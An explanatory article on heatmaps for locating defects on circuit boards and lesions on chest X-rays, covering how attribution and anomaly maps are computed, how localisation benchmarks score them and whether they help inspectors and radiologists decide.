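# Heatmaps for locating defects and lesions in images: what localisation benchmarks measure and whether the maps help people decide

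## What defect and lesion heatmaps are and what they are for

A heatmap is an overlay that assigns a number to each region of an image and shows it as a colour, commonly from blue for low values to red for high ones. In industrial inspection and radiology, heatmaps accompany software that judges each image by computing a score for the whole image. The heatmap marks either where the suspected defect or lesion is or which part of the image the score most depends on, and these can be different places.

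Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, studied two jobs in which people work with such a display. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, a worker compares a photograph of a printed circuit board with one of a faultless board. Software has given the board a quality score from 0 (most certainly defective) to 100 (most certainly faultless), and the worker knows that a score below 90 suggests a defect is more likely. A heatmap marks the spot where a component may be missing or wrong. The worker has about ten seconds to approve or reject the board.

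In the other task, a radiologist decides whether a chest X-ray shows at least one lung lesion. The score again runs from 0 for a near-certain lesion to 100 for a clear image, with a cutoff of 90. A coloured overlay highlights the regions that most influenced the software's prediction. The radiologist can also zoom in, because lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook.

In both jobs the person decides, and the researchers had warned everyone that the software makes mistakes. A heatmap could help by showing the person where to check and by giving them grounds to disbelieve the score. If the score is low but the heatmap highlights a component that is plainly intact, the worker may have good reason to approve the board anyway. In medicine, developers likewise show a heatmap beside each prediction and assume that a reader will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image.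 Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) describe this assumption in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* and consider the evidence for it thin.

### From an image to a verdict

The X-ray score comes from an image classifier, software that computes from an image's pixel values one number for each category it covers, such as "lung lesion". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these numbers using millions of adjustable weights. Engineers train a network on many images whose correct categories are already recorded, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit those records.

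Those records, called labels, usually apply to the whole image. For example, a radiograph may be labelled as showing a collapsed lung, with no record of where the collapse is. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a large collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), were mined from the text of radiology reports. Chapagai and colleagues tested their models on 21,834 of its radiographs, only 171 of which had boxes around the findings.

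Labels of this kind take little extra work because the reports already exist, but training on them doesn't require a classifier to base its score on the lesion. The classifier can instead rely on any image feature that tends to accompany the label. Chapagai and colleagues attribute part of the drop in classifiers' accuracy at a new hospital to these shortcuts, such as traces of how a particular site takes its images.

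The software flags or clears each case by comparing its score with a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of defective or diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it clears. In the X-ray task of Senoner and colleagues, 7 of the 50 images showed a lesion. With the threshold at 90, the software on its own flagged 5 of the 7 (a sensitivity of 71.4%) and cleared 40 of the other 43 (a specificity of 93.0%).

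Plain accuracy would put that at 45 right out of 50, or 90%. This sounds respectable until one considers a program that calls every lung clear, which would reach 86% on the same images. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (sensitivity + specificity)

By this measure the software scores 82.2%, and the program that clears everybody scores 50%, the same as guessing. The circuit-board software caught 26 of 28 defective boards and passed 169 of 172 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

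Lowering the threshold flags more images, which tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. A network can have a good AUROC and still classify images badly at a particular threshold. When Chapagai and colleagues tested a network trained on NIH images on radiographs from Stanford Hospital, its AUROC for edema (fluid in the lungs) stayed above 0.82. But at the threshold they had tuned on NIH images, its sensitivity fell from 0.424 to 0.008, and it flagged only one of the 121 radiographs with edema.

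### Attribution maps, anomaly maps and drawn regions

The overlays on the circuit board and on the chest X-ray look much alike, but their colours stand for different quantities.

The X-ray overlay is an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. After the classifier produces a score, a further calculation, very often Grad-CAM, estimates how much each region contributed to it. A bright region mattered to the score, but it may just as well be healthy tissue or a technician's marker at the edge of the film as a lesion.

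The circuit-board overlay is an anomaly map. Each region's number measures how far it departs from defect-free examples, so bright regions are unusual ones. These can be defects, such as missing components, or harmless changes. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changed lighting as sources of wrong predictions in the factory.

Neither kind of map requires anyone to draw defects beforehand, whereas detectors and segmenters learn from training images on which people have marked the regions by hand. A detector learns to put boxes around objects, and a segmenter learns to mark their pixels. *Red Analyze*, a manual page from the machine-vision company Cognex, describes a tool for finding factory defects that can be trained with or without such drawings. With the "Standard" setting, users outline defects on training images, and the tool then marks defects of the same kinds, measures their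 size and shape, and can separate scratches from blobs. It finds only the kinds of defect that the training images contained, so a tool trained on stains will miss scratches. The "Unsupervised" setting needs only images of good parts and can find defects that nobody foresaw. But it cannot name the type of defect or measure it, works poorly on parts that vary in type or orientation, and is less likely to find thin cracks and scratches.

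According to Cognex's *Review Markings*, the tool shows an anomaly score on screen, along with a heatmap, which the company also calls a deviation map, and outlines around the suspect areas. An operator can hardly tell from the colours how the engineers trained the tool.

The difference matters when someone compares the maps with regions that experts drew. A segmenter is trained to reproduce such regions, whereas an attribution map matches them only as a by-product, if at all. MVTec (2021), another maker of machine-vision software, told its users that its Grad-CAM heatmap cannot serve as a basis for segmentation. It showed heatmaps of two contaminated pills, one that matched the true region reasonably well and one that did not.

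### Localisation, faithfulness and usefulness

People who ask whether a heatmap is good may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same map.

One question is whether a heatmap highlights the same region that an expert marked. The expert's box or pixel mask is called the annotation, and localisation means how well the heatmap's position matches it. A simple measure of localisation is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the highest point of the heatmap falls inside the annotation.

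Another question is whether the heatmap shows what the model's output depends on, which is called faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, uses a strict definition in which a faithful explanation identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Looking at the map cannot show whether it is faithful. The same paper cites earlier tests in which some methods were insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels used in training, so a convincing heatmap may depend little on the model it is meant to explain.

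A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still score badly on localisation. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain and score badly against an annotation of the collapsed lung, while a vague map that happened to cover the lung would score well and hide the shortcut. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a new way to compute attribution maps, traces the problem to the annotations. Experts can mark where a target is but not the evidence a model relies on, because that evidence is internal to the model, so a localisation score is only a proxy for faithfulness.

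*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examines a public collection of brain tumour images. Earlier work had found that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from parts of the data other than the tumour. A heatmap concentrated on the tumour would look right to a neurologist, but it would not prove that the tumour's pixels had the most influence on the model's output.

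A heatmap is useful if it improves the decisions of the person looking at it. Measuring usefulness requires comparing people who see the AI's score and the heatmap with people who see the same score alone. In the studies, this second condition is called "black-box AI", though "score-only AI" is a plainer name. Senoner and colleagues used this design at Siemens and with the radiologists, so that any difference between the groups could come only from the heatmap. Comparing people who have the full AI display with people who have no AI doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect, since the score alone may account for the whole gain.

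A well-placed or faithful map is not necessarily useful. A perfectly placed mark adds little if the inspector would have spotted the defect anyway. A faithful map that highlights a chest drain could be very useful to a radiologist who understands what it means, but worthless to one who mistakes the highlighted area for a lesion.

Most benchmarks measure only localisation, in large part because it takes less work to test than faithfulness or usefulness. A localisation benchmark is a set of annotated images, and a computer can score any number of new methods against the annotations without further human work. Testing faithfulness means altering the images and running the model again, and researchers disagree about how to alter them. Testing usefulness means finding inspectors or radiologists and taking up their working time. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies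 from industry and medicine, compared methods on fidelity (roughly, faithfulness), robustness, complexity and localisation accuracy, and left validation with users for future work. Chapagai and colleagues summarise earlier medical studies as examining "whether a map looks right".

### Who sees the map, and at what point

In electronics factories, the person who sees the heatmap is often checking boards that another machine has flagged. An automated optical inspection machine photographs each assembled board and flags the suspicious ones, most of which can be fine. Siemens reports in *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* that the machines at its plant in Rastatt, Germany, used to flag 40% of boards and that 97.5% of those flags were false. An operator therefore had to check 400 of every 1,000 boards by hand to find 10 faulty ones. The plant's head of process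 and technology describes the resulting "alarm fatigue", which makes operators more likely to pass a faulty board.

Yamaha sells software for this second check. Its *Reducing Workload and Retaining Expertise with AI Inspection* describes a workstation that shows the inspector the AI's opinion and a confidence score when they look at a flagged site on a rejected board. For soldering defects such as contamination or bridges (solder that joins two contacts by mistake), the software shows that confidence as a heatmap and an anomaly index, according to Dataweek's *Extending AI assistance in AOI* (2025). The inspector then decides whether the alarm was false. Boards that the first machine wrongly passed never reach the workstation, so a heatmap there cannot help the inspector find their defects.

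Medical products differ in when the reader sees the marks. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray product from the Indian company Qure.ai, in January 2026 (FDA, 2026). It highlights suspicious regions on a copy of the X-ray. Radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors see the highlights while they read the image, which is called concurrent reading. Under its FDA record, VisiRad XR, which marks possible lung nodules, may show its marks only after the physician has made an initial interpretation. The same order applies to a mammography product that shows true heatmaps with an abnormality score for each lesion, according to the copy of its FDA record in Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG*. Marks shown during the reading can steer the search from the start, rather than only prompt a second look afterwards.

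US rules for the Lunit product's device class require the maker to test how accurately the device localises findings on its own and, separately, to show that physicians detect or diagnose better with its help. The rules do not require a test of faithfulness, and the reader study they do require need not isolate the effect of the heatmap. In Lunit's study, 12 radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without the device, and their AUROC was 0.805 with it and 0.754 without it. Because the device provided both a heatmap and abnormality scores, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

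## How the heatmaps are computed

Most attribution maps and anomaly maps are computed from the grids of numbers that a neural network produces between its input and its output. An attribution map is the sum of these grids, each weighted by its contribution to the output score. An anomaly map shows how much the grids differ from those of defect-free examples.

### CAM and the class score

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a grid whose numbers are high wherever the image contains a certain pattern. The grid is far coarser than the image. Chapagai and colleagues used DenseNet-121, which turns a chest X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 cells. Other classifiers often end with 7 × 7 grids.

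Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a simple final stage, or head. The head averages each feature map over all its cells, which is known as global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a weight fixed during training and adds up the products. Write Fₖ(x, y) for the value of feature map k in cell (x, y), wₖ for its weight for the class in question, and Z for the number of cells. Leaving aside a constant called the bias, the class score is

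S = Σₖ wₖ × [ (1/Z) Σₓ,ᵧ Fₖ(x, y) ]

The order of the two sums makes no difference. Summing over the feature maps first leaves one number for each cell, and this grid is the CAM:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(x, y)

The score is then the mean of the grid, S = (1/Z) Σₓ,ᵧ M(x, y). Zhou and colleagues pooled by summing instead of averaging, so their score is the total. To draw the heatmap, a program enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the four nearest cells. It then rescales the values and colours them.

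For example, suppose a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps, F₁ with a weight of 1 and F₂ with a weight of −0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAM: F₁ − 0.5 × F₂ | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 |

The head computes 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is also the mean of the CAM. The top left cell raises the class score and the other three lower it slightly.

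### Grad-CAM

Many networks have several more layers between the feature maps and the score, so no single weight belongs to each feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients instead. The gradient ∂S/∂Fₖ(x, y) is the rate at which the class score changes when one number in a feature map increases slightly. Its average over all cells serves as the weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₓ,ᵧ ∂S/∂Fₖ(x, y)

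L(x, y) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Fₖ(x, y) )

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted only the regions that raise the score for the chosen class, and they reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. On a large set of everyday photographs, leaving out the ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. The drawback in a yes-or-no task such as finding a lesion is that tissue that lowered the lesion score gets the same colour as tissue that had no effect on it.

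The map was computed from the last convolutional layer, where the features are most specific to objects but still correspond to positions in the image. Maps from progressively earlier layers were less accurate at localisation.

In the 2 × 2 example, adding 1 to any cell of F₁ raises its average, and therefore the score, by 0.25. The same step in F₂ lowers the score by 0.125. Weighting the maps by 0.25 and −0.125 and adding them gives 0.875 in the top left cell and −0.125 elsewhere, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The result is the positive part of the CAM divided by four, the number of cells. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in this way, up to a constant factor, for any network with a pooling head. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs and found differences of at most 0.000015 on maps that peaked at 31.25.

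In a network of this kind, the CAM is the score spread over space. Chapagai and colleagues call it a "spatial rearrangement" of evidence that the score already summarises. A radiologist who sees a high score beside a bright map is seeing the same evidence twice, so the map can't corroborate the score as a second test or a colleague's reading could. The position of the bright region is new information, since many different maps have the same mean. Experiments are needed to show whether that position helps reveal mistakes.

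A vivid red spot doesn't mean that the network gave the class a high score, because rescaling the map before display removes its link to the size of the score. A common formula subtracts the map's minimum and divides by its range, so every map runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the weight of F₂ in the example were −2 instead of −0.5. The score would drop from 0.5 to −1, which might change the result from "defect" to "no defect". Grad-CAM would still produce one positive cell and three zeros, and the two maps would be identical after rescaling.

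### Maps from altered images

Another way to find out which regions matter is to change them and run the network again. To make an occlusion map, a program slides a blank square across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. The program needs no access to the network's interior, but centring the square on every pixel of a 224 × 224 image takes about 50,000 runs. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares with sides from 10 to 90 pixels and judged 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. In their examples, Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with a tiny fraction of the computation.

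LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many regions at a time. Chapagai and colleagues divided each radiograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and made 1,000 copies with different patches set to zero. LIME then fits a simple formula to the network's outputs:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

Here zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted βⱼ is patch j's value on the heatmap.

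SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it is revealed, averaged over every order in which the regions of the image could be revealed one at a time. Calculating this exactly requires the score for every combination of visible regions, which for a 7 × 7 grid is 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, so programs approximate it. Chapagai and colleagues used a version that averages gradients at points between the radiograph being explained and others drawn from a set of 50 reference radiographs, with 100 samples for each explanation.

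These methods can disagree about a single prediction even when each is computed correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose an X-ray has two shadows, either of which is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1. Hiding one shadow doesn't change the score while the other is visible, so an occlusion map made with a square too small to cover both gives each a value of 0. SHAP gives each shadow 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds to the score if it appears first and the 0 it adds if it appears second. A radiologist would therefore see two bright spots on the SHAP map and none on the occlusion map.

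The filler is another source of disagreement. A black square on a chest X-ray might resemble a pocket of air, and the network's training images contained no such squares. Tests of faithfulness have the same weakness, according to *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*.

Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and compared the methods by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering of cases and 0 means no relation. For their convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated fairly well (0.657 to 0.792), while LIME correlated weakly with both (0.063 to 0.454). Even the higher figures may overstate how well the maps agree, because two maps can be equally concentrated on the chest but highlight different lungs.

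The review *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* describes a practical choice between fast but coarse gradient maps and more detailed perturbation maps that require more computation and are less robust. Speed probably determines the choice for most inspection lines. Chapagai and colleagues obtained maps for all 14 findings from one pass through their convolutional network, but the computation required for LIME and SHAP limited them to at most 500 radiographs per site.

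### Why Grad-CAM suits vision transformers less well

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token, instead of producing the kind of feature maps that Grad-CAM requires. The transformer in the study by Chapagai and colleagues had 400 patch tokens in a 20 × 20 grid, plus a class token that doesn't correspond to any place in the image. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token using information from all the others.

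A program can lay the patch tokens out as a grid and apply the Grad-CAM formulas, but attention mixes information between tokens. After several layers, the token for the upper left corner may carry information from the whole image. The last layer poses a more basic problem because a standard transformer computes the class score from the class token alone. The final patch tokens therefore don't affect the score, and their gradients are zero. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found that maps from this layer can be nearly blank.

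Anyone who uses the method must therefore choose a layer, a place within the layer and a way of averaging the gradients. Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible maps for one standard transformer. On a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and others looked almost inverted. Researchers seldom explain their choice. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. This leaves researchers free to pick the map that looks best. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reports that its good transformer maps were rare and came from whichever layer happened to work for the image.

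The chest X-ray results support the same conclusion. For findings that the transformer flagged, its median Grad-CAM map was hardly more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map would be (0.98 to 1.21 times, compared with 1.55 to 1.67 times for the convolutional network). On the transformer, Grad-CAM also correlated weakly with LIME and SHAP (0.079 to 0.222), although LIME and SHAP agreed moderately with each other. This suggests that the problem is more with Grad-CAM than with the transformer.

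### Anomaly maps

The standard example of an anomaly map comes from PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. PatchCore uses a convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs and keeps its weights fixed, so nothing has to be trained on the product itself.

The engineer first runs photographs of defect-free parts through the network and keeps the numbers from its middle layers. The deepest layers are less suitable because they have lost fine detail and are specialised for classifying everyday objects. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a typical set-up, which divides each image into a 28 × 28 grid of 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. Two or three hundred images yield about 200,000 patches.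 PatchCore keeps a subset of these, called the memory bank, chosen so that no discarded patch is far from a retained one. Abbas and colleagues kept 1%, which left 470 patches for toothbrushes and 3,065 for hazelnuts.

For a new image, the program describes each patch p in the same way and finds its distance to the nearest patch m in the bank B:

a(p) = min ‖p − m‖, over all m in B

The less a patch resembles anything in the bank, the higher its value. The program arranges the 784 values in a grid by patch position, enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation and blurs the result. Roth and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a width (σ) of 4 pixels, which they say they did not optimise. Five years later, *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the same method with the same blur width.

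PatchCore scores the whole image by taking the largest patch distance and adjusting it for how rare the matching patch is within the bank. Its anomaly map isn't independent of that score either, so a hot spot doesn't give a worker separate evidence that a high score is right.

The bank contains no examples of defects and no information about what the part is for, so the map can show only where an image is unusual, not what the defect is or whether it matters. Abbas and colleagues show sound toothbrushes and metal nuts whose heatmaps are hot everywhere because the bank lacked their harmless variations. They then simulated an inspector who reviewed errors and marked the false alarms as normal, and the program added patches from those images to the bank. Only the bank changed, but after 16 to 25 reviews the detector no longer flagged other sound parts that it had previously flagged by mistake.

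PatchCore can make the opposite mistake. It compares each patch with the entire bank, regardless of where on the part the stored patches came from, so an intact component in the wrong place may look normal.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, made anomaly maps of chest X-rays by comparing each patch only with patches at the same position in 1,000 other radiographs. Those radiographs had no labels, so the reference was a hospital population, not a set of healthy people. Which patches count as unusual depends on the network's features as well as on the reference images, and the choice of network made a large difference. Boxes drawn from the maps met a lenient standard of overlap with the annotation in 54% of cases with one network pretrained on radiographs, 35% with another such network, and 15% with a network pretrained on natural images.

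Reconstruction-based methods train a network to reproduce defect-free images, or the features of such images. The network is expected to reproduce anything unfamiliar poorly, so the difference between the input and its reproduction serves as the anomaly map. *SwinAD* (2026), for example, compares reconstructed with actual features at several levels of detail, enlarges the differences to a common size, combines them and smooths the result. Early image-based versions tended to blur fine texture, according to Abbas and colleagues, which could make intricate but defect-free surfaces look anomalous.

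A reconstruction network has no bank to search, so it can be much faster. In *A Comprehensive Library for Benchmarking Multi-class Visual Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) had each method handle 15 kinds of product with a single model. PatchCore took more than nine hours to process the test images, while a reconstruction method called RD took 13 seconds.

### What happens to small defects

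Enlarging a coarse grid makes it look smooth but adds no detail. One cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 2% of the image. The annotations in Qiu's chest X-ray data typically cover 8.2% of the image, or about four cells. A small nodule can fit inside a single cell, and interpolation spreads that cell's value over its neighbours, so the coloured patch is much larger than the nodule.

Zhou and colleagues attributed poor localisation in one of their networks to its 7 × 7 grid. They removed some of its last layers to get a 14 × 14 grid, then added a new layer. The localisation error for the network's five best guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

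In factory inspection, detail can be lost before the network receives the image. Roth and colleagues shrank their photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and cropped them to 224 × 224. At that scale, a flaw 16 pixels across in a 2,048-pixel photograph would be two pixels across, a quarter of the width of a cell in a 28 × 28 grid. *Real-IAD D3* (2025) found a similar effect in 3D scans of small parts. When the scans kept only one point in 40, flaws visible at full resolution became hard to detect or disappeared.

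Smoothing then weakens the remaining signal, especially from small defects. Suppose a pinhole makes a single cell of the 28 × 28 grid stand out. After enlargement to 224 × 224 pixels and a blur of σ = 4, the peak keeps only a little over a third of its height, while a hot area five cells wide keeps nearly all of its height. A smear of dust that wide can therefore appear brighter than the pinhole even if it is only half as unusual. Because PatchCore computes its image score from the distances before smoothing, a part can get a high score even though its heatmap barely shows what caused it.

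*FATE* (2026) deals with this by subtracting a broadly blurred copy of the map from the original. This removes gradual changes in lighting but leaves the narrow peaks produced by scratches and small holes. It might remove a wide, even stain too, but the method also scores a second version of the map, from which it subtracts only the median.

Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2025), in *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection*, found that inspecting a photograph at full resolution, one tile at a time, creates new errors. On images of a metal grid, the tiled detector flagged harmless texture that is invisible at low resolution, and it marked a large break only in disconnected pieces. Their system, HiAD, softens the fine texture by mixing in features from smaller copies of the image. It also runs a separate detector on a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and keeps the higher of the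 two anomaly values at each pixel.

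## How a heatmap is scored against an annotation

A benchmark scores a heatmap by comparing its values with a region an expert drew. Some measures use only the highest point of the map, some use a box drawn around the hot area, and others use every pixel. The same map can score 99% on one measure and zero on another, so a published score means little without the exact definition of the measure.

### Where annotations come from

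Factory benchmarks usually come with pixel masks. *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, 2019) provides pixel-accurate outlines for every defective image, 1,888 regions in all. Boxes are more common for radiographs because they are quicker to draw. For the NIH collection *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), a board-certified radiologist received an image and the name of one disease, and boxed only that disease. Other lesions in the same image may have no box, and an anomaly map gets no credit for finding an unboxed lesion.

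A box also includes some of the area around the defect. For example, a scratch 100 pixels long and 3 pixels wide that runs diagonally across a metal plate covers 300 pixels, but the upright box around it covers about 5,000. A heatmap that traced the scratch perfectly would fill only 6% of the box.

Experts can agree that a defect exists and roughly where it is, yet draw different boundaries. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal in factories. In the parts it examines, gouges blend into reflections on the metal, so the edge of the damage is hard to see. Other defects have no natural edge. Fluid in a lung may fade out, and for a missing component one person might outline the bare contacts while another outlines the whole space it should fill.

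Qiu compared regions that two groups of radiologists had drawn on the same chest X-rays with the same instructions. Across 1,294 pairs, the median region covered 11.5% of the image in one group and 19.4% in the other. In the median pair, the first group's region was 68% as large as the second's. Even if the smaller region lay entirely inside the larger one, their IoU would be only 0.68. A heatmap that scores 0.68 against one of these groups may be as good as a radiologist, and small differences between methods near that level could reflect drawing habits.

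Szklarzewski and colleagues suggest also reporting the distance between the centres of the two regions. This centroid distance is zero when a small outline is centred in a large one, so it separates disagreement about location from disagreement about extent. But it does not measure size or shape, so a ring-shaped mark centred on a defect would also score zero.

### Scores taken straight from the map

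The hit rate, also called the pointing game, checks only whether the map's highest point lies inside the annotation, so it needs no threshold. It suits a reader who will look first at the reddest spot. The rest of the map doesn't affect the result, so a map whose highest peak is correct gets full credit even if it has five false peaks almost as high. Larger annotations are also much easier to hit by chance. A random point lands in a region covering 20% of the image one time in five, but in a region covering 0.1% only one time in a thousand.

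A coarse map can also be scored as missing a small lesion even when its hottest cell contains it. Bilinear enlargement leaves the highest point at or near the centre of that cell. On a 224-pixel image with a 7 × 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide. If a 10-pixel nodule lies in the corner of the hottest cell, the peak falls outside the nodule and the image counts as a miss.

Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. It is the share of the map's total that falls inside the annotation:

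relevance mass accuracy = sum of values inside the annotation ÷ sum of all values

This measure penalises scattered false highlights, which the hit rate does not. The two scores can differ considerably. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary brain tumour classifier had a hit rate of 27%, but only 11% of their total value lay inside the tumour.

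Relevance mass accuracy doesn't show whether the map covers the defect. A map with a single hot pixel inside a large tumour and zeros elsewhere scores 100%. The measure is also sensitive to faint background values, because there are so many of them. If a defect fills 1% of an image, and the map has a value of 1 there and 0.1 everywhere else, only 9% of the map's total lies inside the defect. Subtracting the map's minimum first, as the usual display formula does, raises the score to 100%. The measure is therefore awkward for anomaly maps, whose distances are seldom exactly zero on sound material.

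### From map to box

Benchmarks for chest X-rays often compare boxes, so a program must first turn the map into a box. Qiu's procedure follows the usual convention:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Keep the pixels above a threshold, here 0.5.
3. Group the kept pixels into connected components, which are patches whose pixels touch each other.
4. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the largest component.

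Because of the rescaling, every map that isn't completely flat yields a box, however faint it was.

Wang and colleagues rescaled the heatmap to run from 0 to 255, chose thresholds of 60 and 180 (0.235 and 0.706 on a scale of 0 to 1), and drew a box around every isolated patch at each threshold. *CLARiTy* (2025), which introduces a classifier for chest X-rays, objects that these thresholds were not calibrated to the model or the data, although accuracy is sensitive to them.

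The box also depends on the rule for choosing a component. Suppose a map has a broad warm patch over the left lung and a small, much hotter spot over the right lung, both above the threshold. Qiu's standard rule boxes the patch on the left. A rule that keeps the component containing the map's highest point boxes the spot on the right. A third rule draws one box around all the pixels above the threshold, stretching across both lungs and the heart between them. A radiologist looking at the heatmap would see both highlights whichever rule was used.

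*CLARiTy* uses two thresholds. The lower one outlines a patch, and the program keeps the patch only if it contains a core of at least four pixels above the higher one. This discards weak, isolated highlights. The final box lies between the box around the core and the box around the patch, with an adjustment to its size. But the method has five settings for each finding, and fitting them requires images with expert boxes. Researchers often use heatmaps to avoid needing such images.

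If a program can draw several boxes, the benchmark also has to account for the wrong ones, or a method could improve its chances by drawing boxes everywhere. Wang and colleagues reported the average number of false boxes alongside accuracy. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) instead reports precision, here the share of drawn boxes that match. If a program draws four boxes and one matches the only annotated box in the image, precision is 25%.

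### Overlap between prediction and annotation

Let P be the predicted region, A the annotation, and |P| the number of pixels in P. The two usual measures of overlap are

IoU = |P ∩ A| ÷ |P ∪ A|

intersection over the predicted box = |P ∩ A| ÷ |P|

The intersection P ∩ A contains the pixels in both regions, and the union P ∪ A contains those in either. Both formulas work for masks as well as boxes.

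IoU falls when the prediction is too large or too small. A box that encloses the annotation and has twice its area scores 0.5, as does a box that lies inside the annotation and has half its area. Qiu points out that a box with ρ times the annotation's area cannot score above 1/ρ, however well centred it is.

IoU also penalises the same position error more heavily when the defect is small. If two 100 × 100 pixel boxes are offset by 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, their IoU is 0.85. The same offset reduces the IoU of two 8 × 8 boxes to 0.14, though an inspector would probably find both marks equally helpful.

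Most chest X-ray results therefore use a cutoff and report the share of boxes that reach it. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* counts a box as correct from an IoU of 0.1, and Qiu reports cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.75. At 0.1, a box that contains the whole lesion passes even if it is nine times the lesion's size. Such a box may be enough to direct a radiologist to the right part of the lung, but it doesn't show where the lesion ends.

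Wang and colleagues introduced intersection over the predicted box for this task because their coarse heatmaps produced boxes larger than the annotations, but it barely raises the scores of those boxes. When a predicted box P contains the whole annotation A, the intersection is A and the union is P, so this measure and IoU both equal |A| ÷ |P|. The measure mainly raises the scores of small boxes, because any box entirely inside the annotation scores 1, even a single pixel in the middle of an enlarged heart. Qiu therefore bases comparisons between methods on IoU.

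The way accuracy is averaged can also change the score. Qiu distinguishes pooled accuracy, the share of all boxes that pass, from the class average, the mean of the accuracies for each finding. In the NIH collection, each finding has between 79 and 180 boxes. If a method got all 180 boxes right for one finding and all 79 wrong for another, its pooled accuracy over the two findings would be 69.5% and its class average 50%.

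### Scores computed pixel by pixel

Industrial benchmarks usually skip the box and treat each pixel as a separate case. At a given threshold, a marked defect pixel is a true positive (TP) and a marked normal pixel is a false positive (FP). Unmarked defect pixels are false negatives (FN), and unmarked normal pixels are true negatives (TN). The basic rates are

true-positive rate, or recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

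false-positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

In the same notation, IoU is TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN).

Pixel AUROC summarises the first two rates over all thresholds. Like the AUROC for whole images, it is a ranking probability, here the probability that a random defect pixel has a higher value than a random normal one. Its weakness is that nearly all pixels are normal, and most of those are easy to distinguish from defect pixels.

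A heatmap can have excellent true-positive and false-positive rates even when most of the area it marks is normal. If an image has 1,000,000 pixels and a 1,000-pixel defect, a map that marks the whole defect and 1% of the normal pixels at some threshold has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. That 1% is 9,990 pixels, about ten times the area of the defect. Precision is therefore 1,000 ÷ 10,990, or about 9%, and IoU is the same because the map missed no defect pixels.

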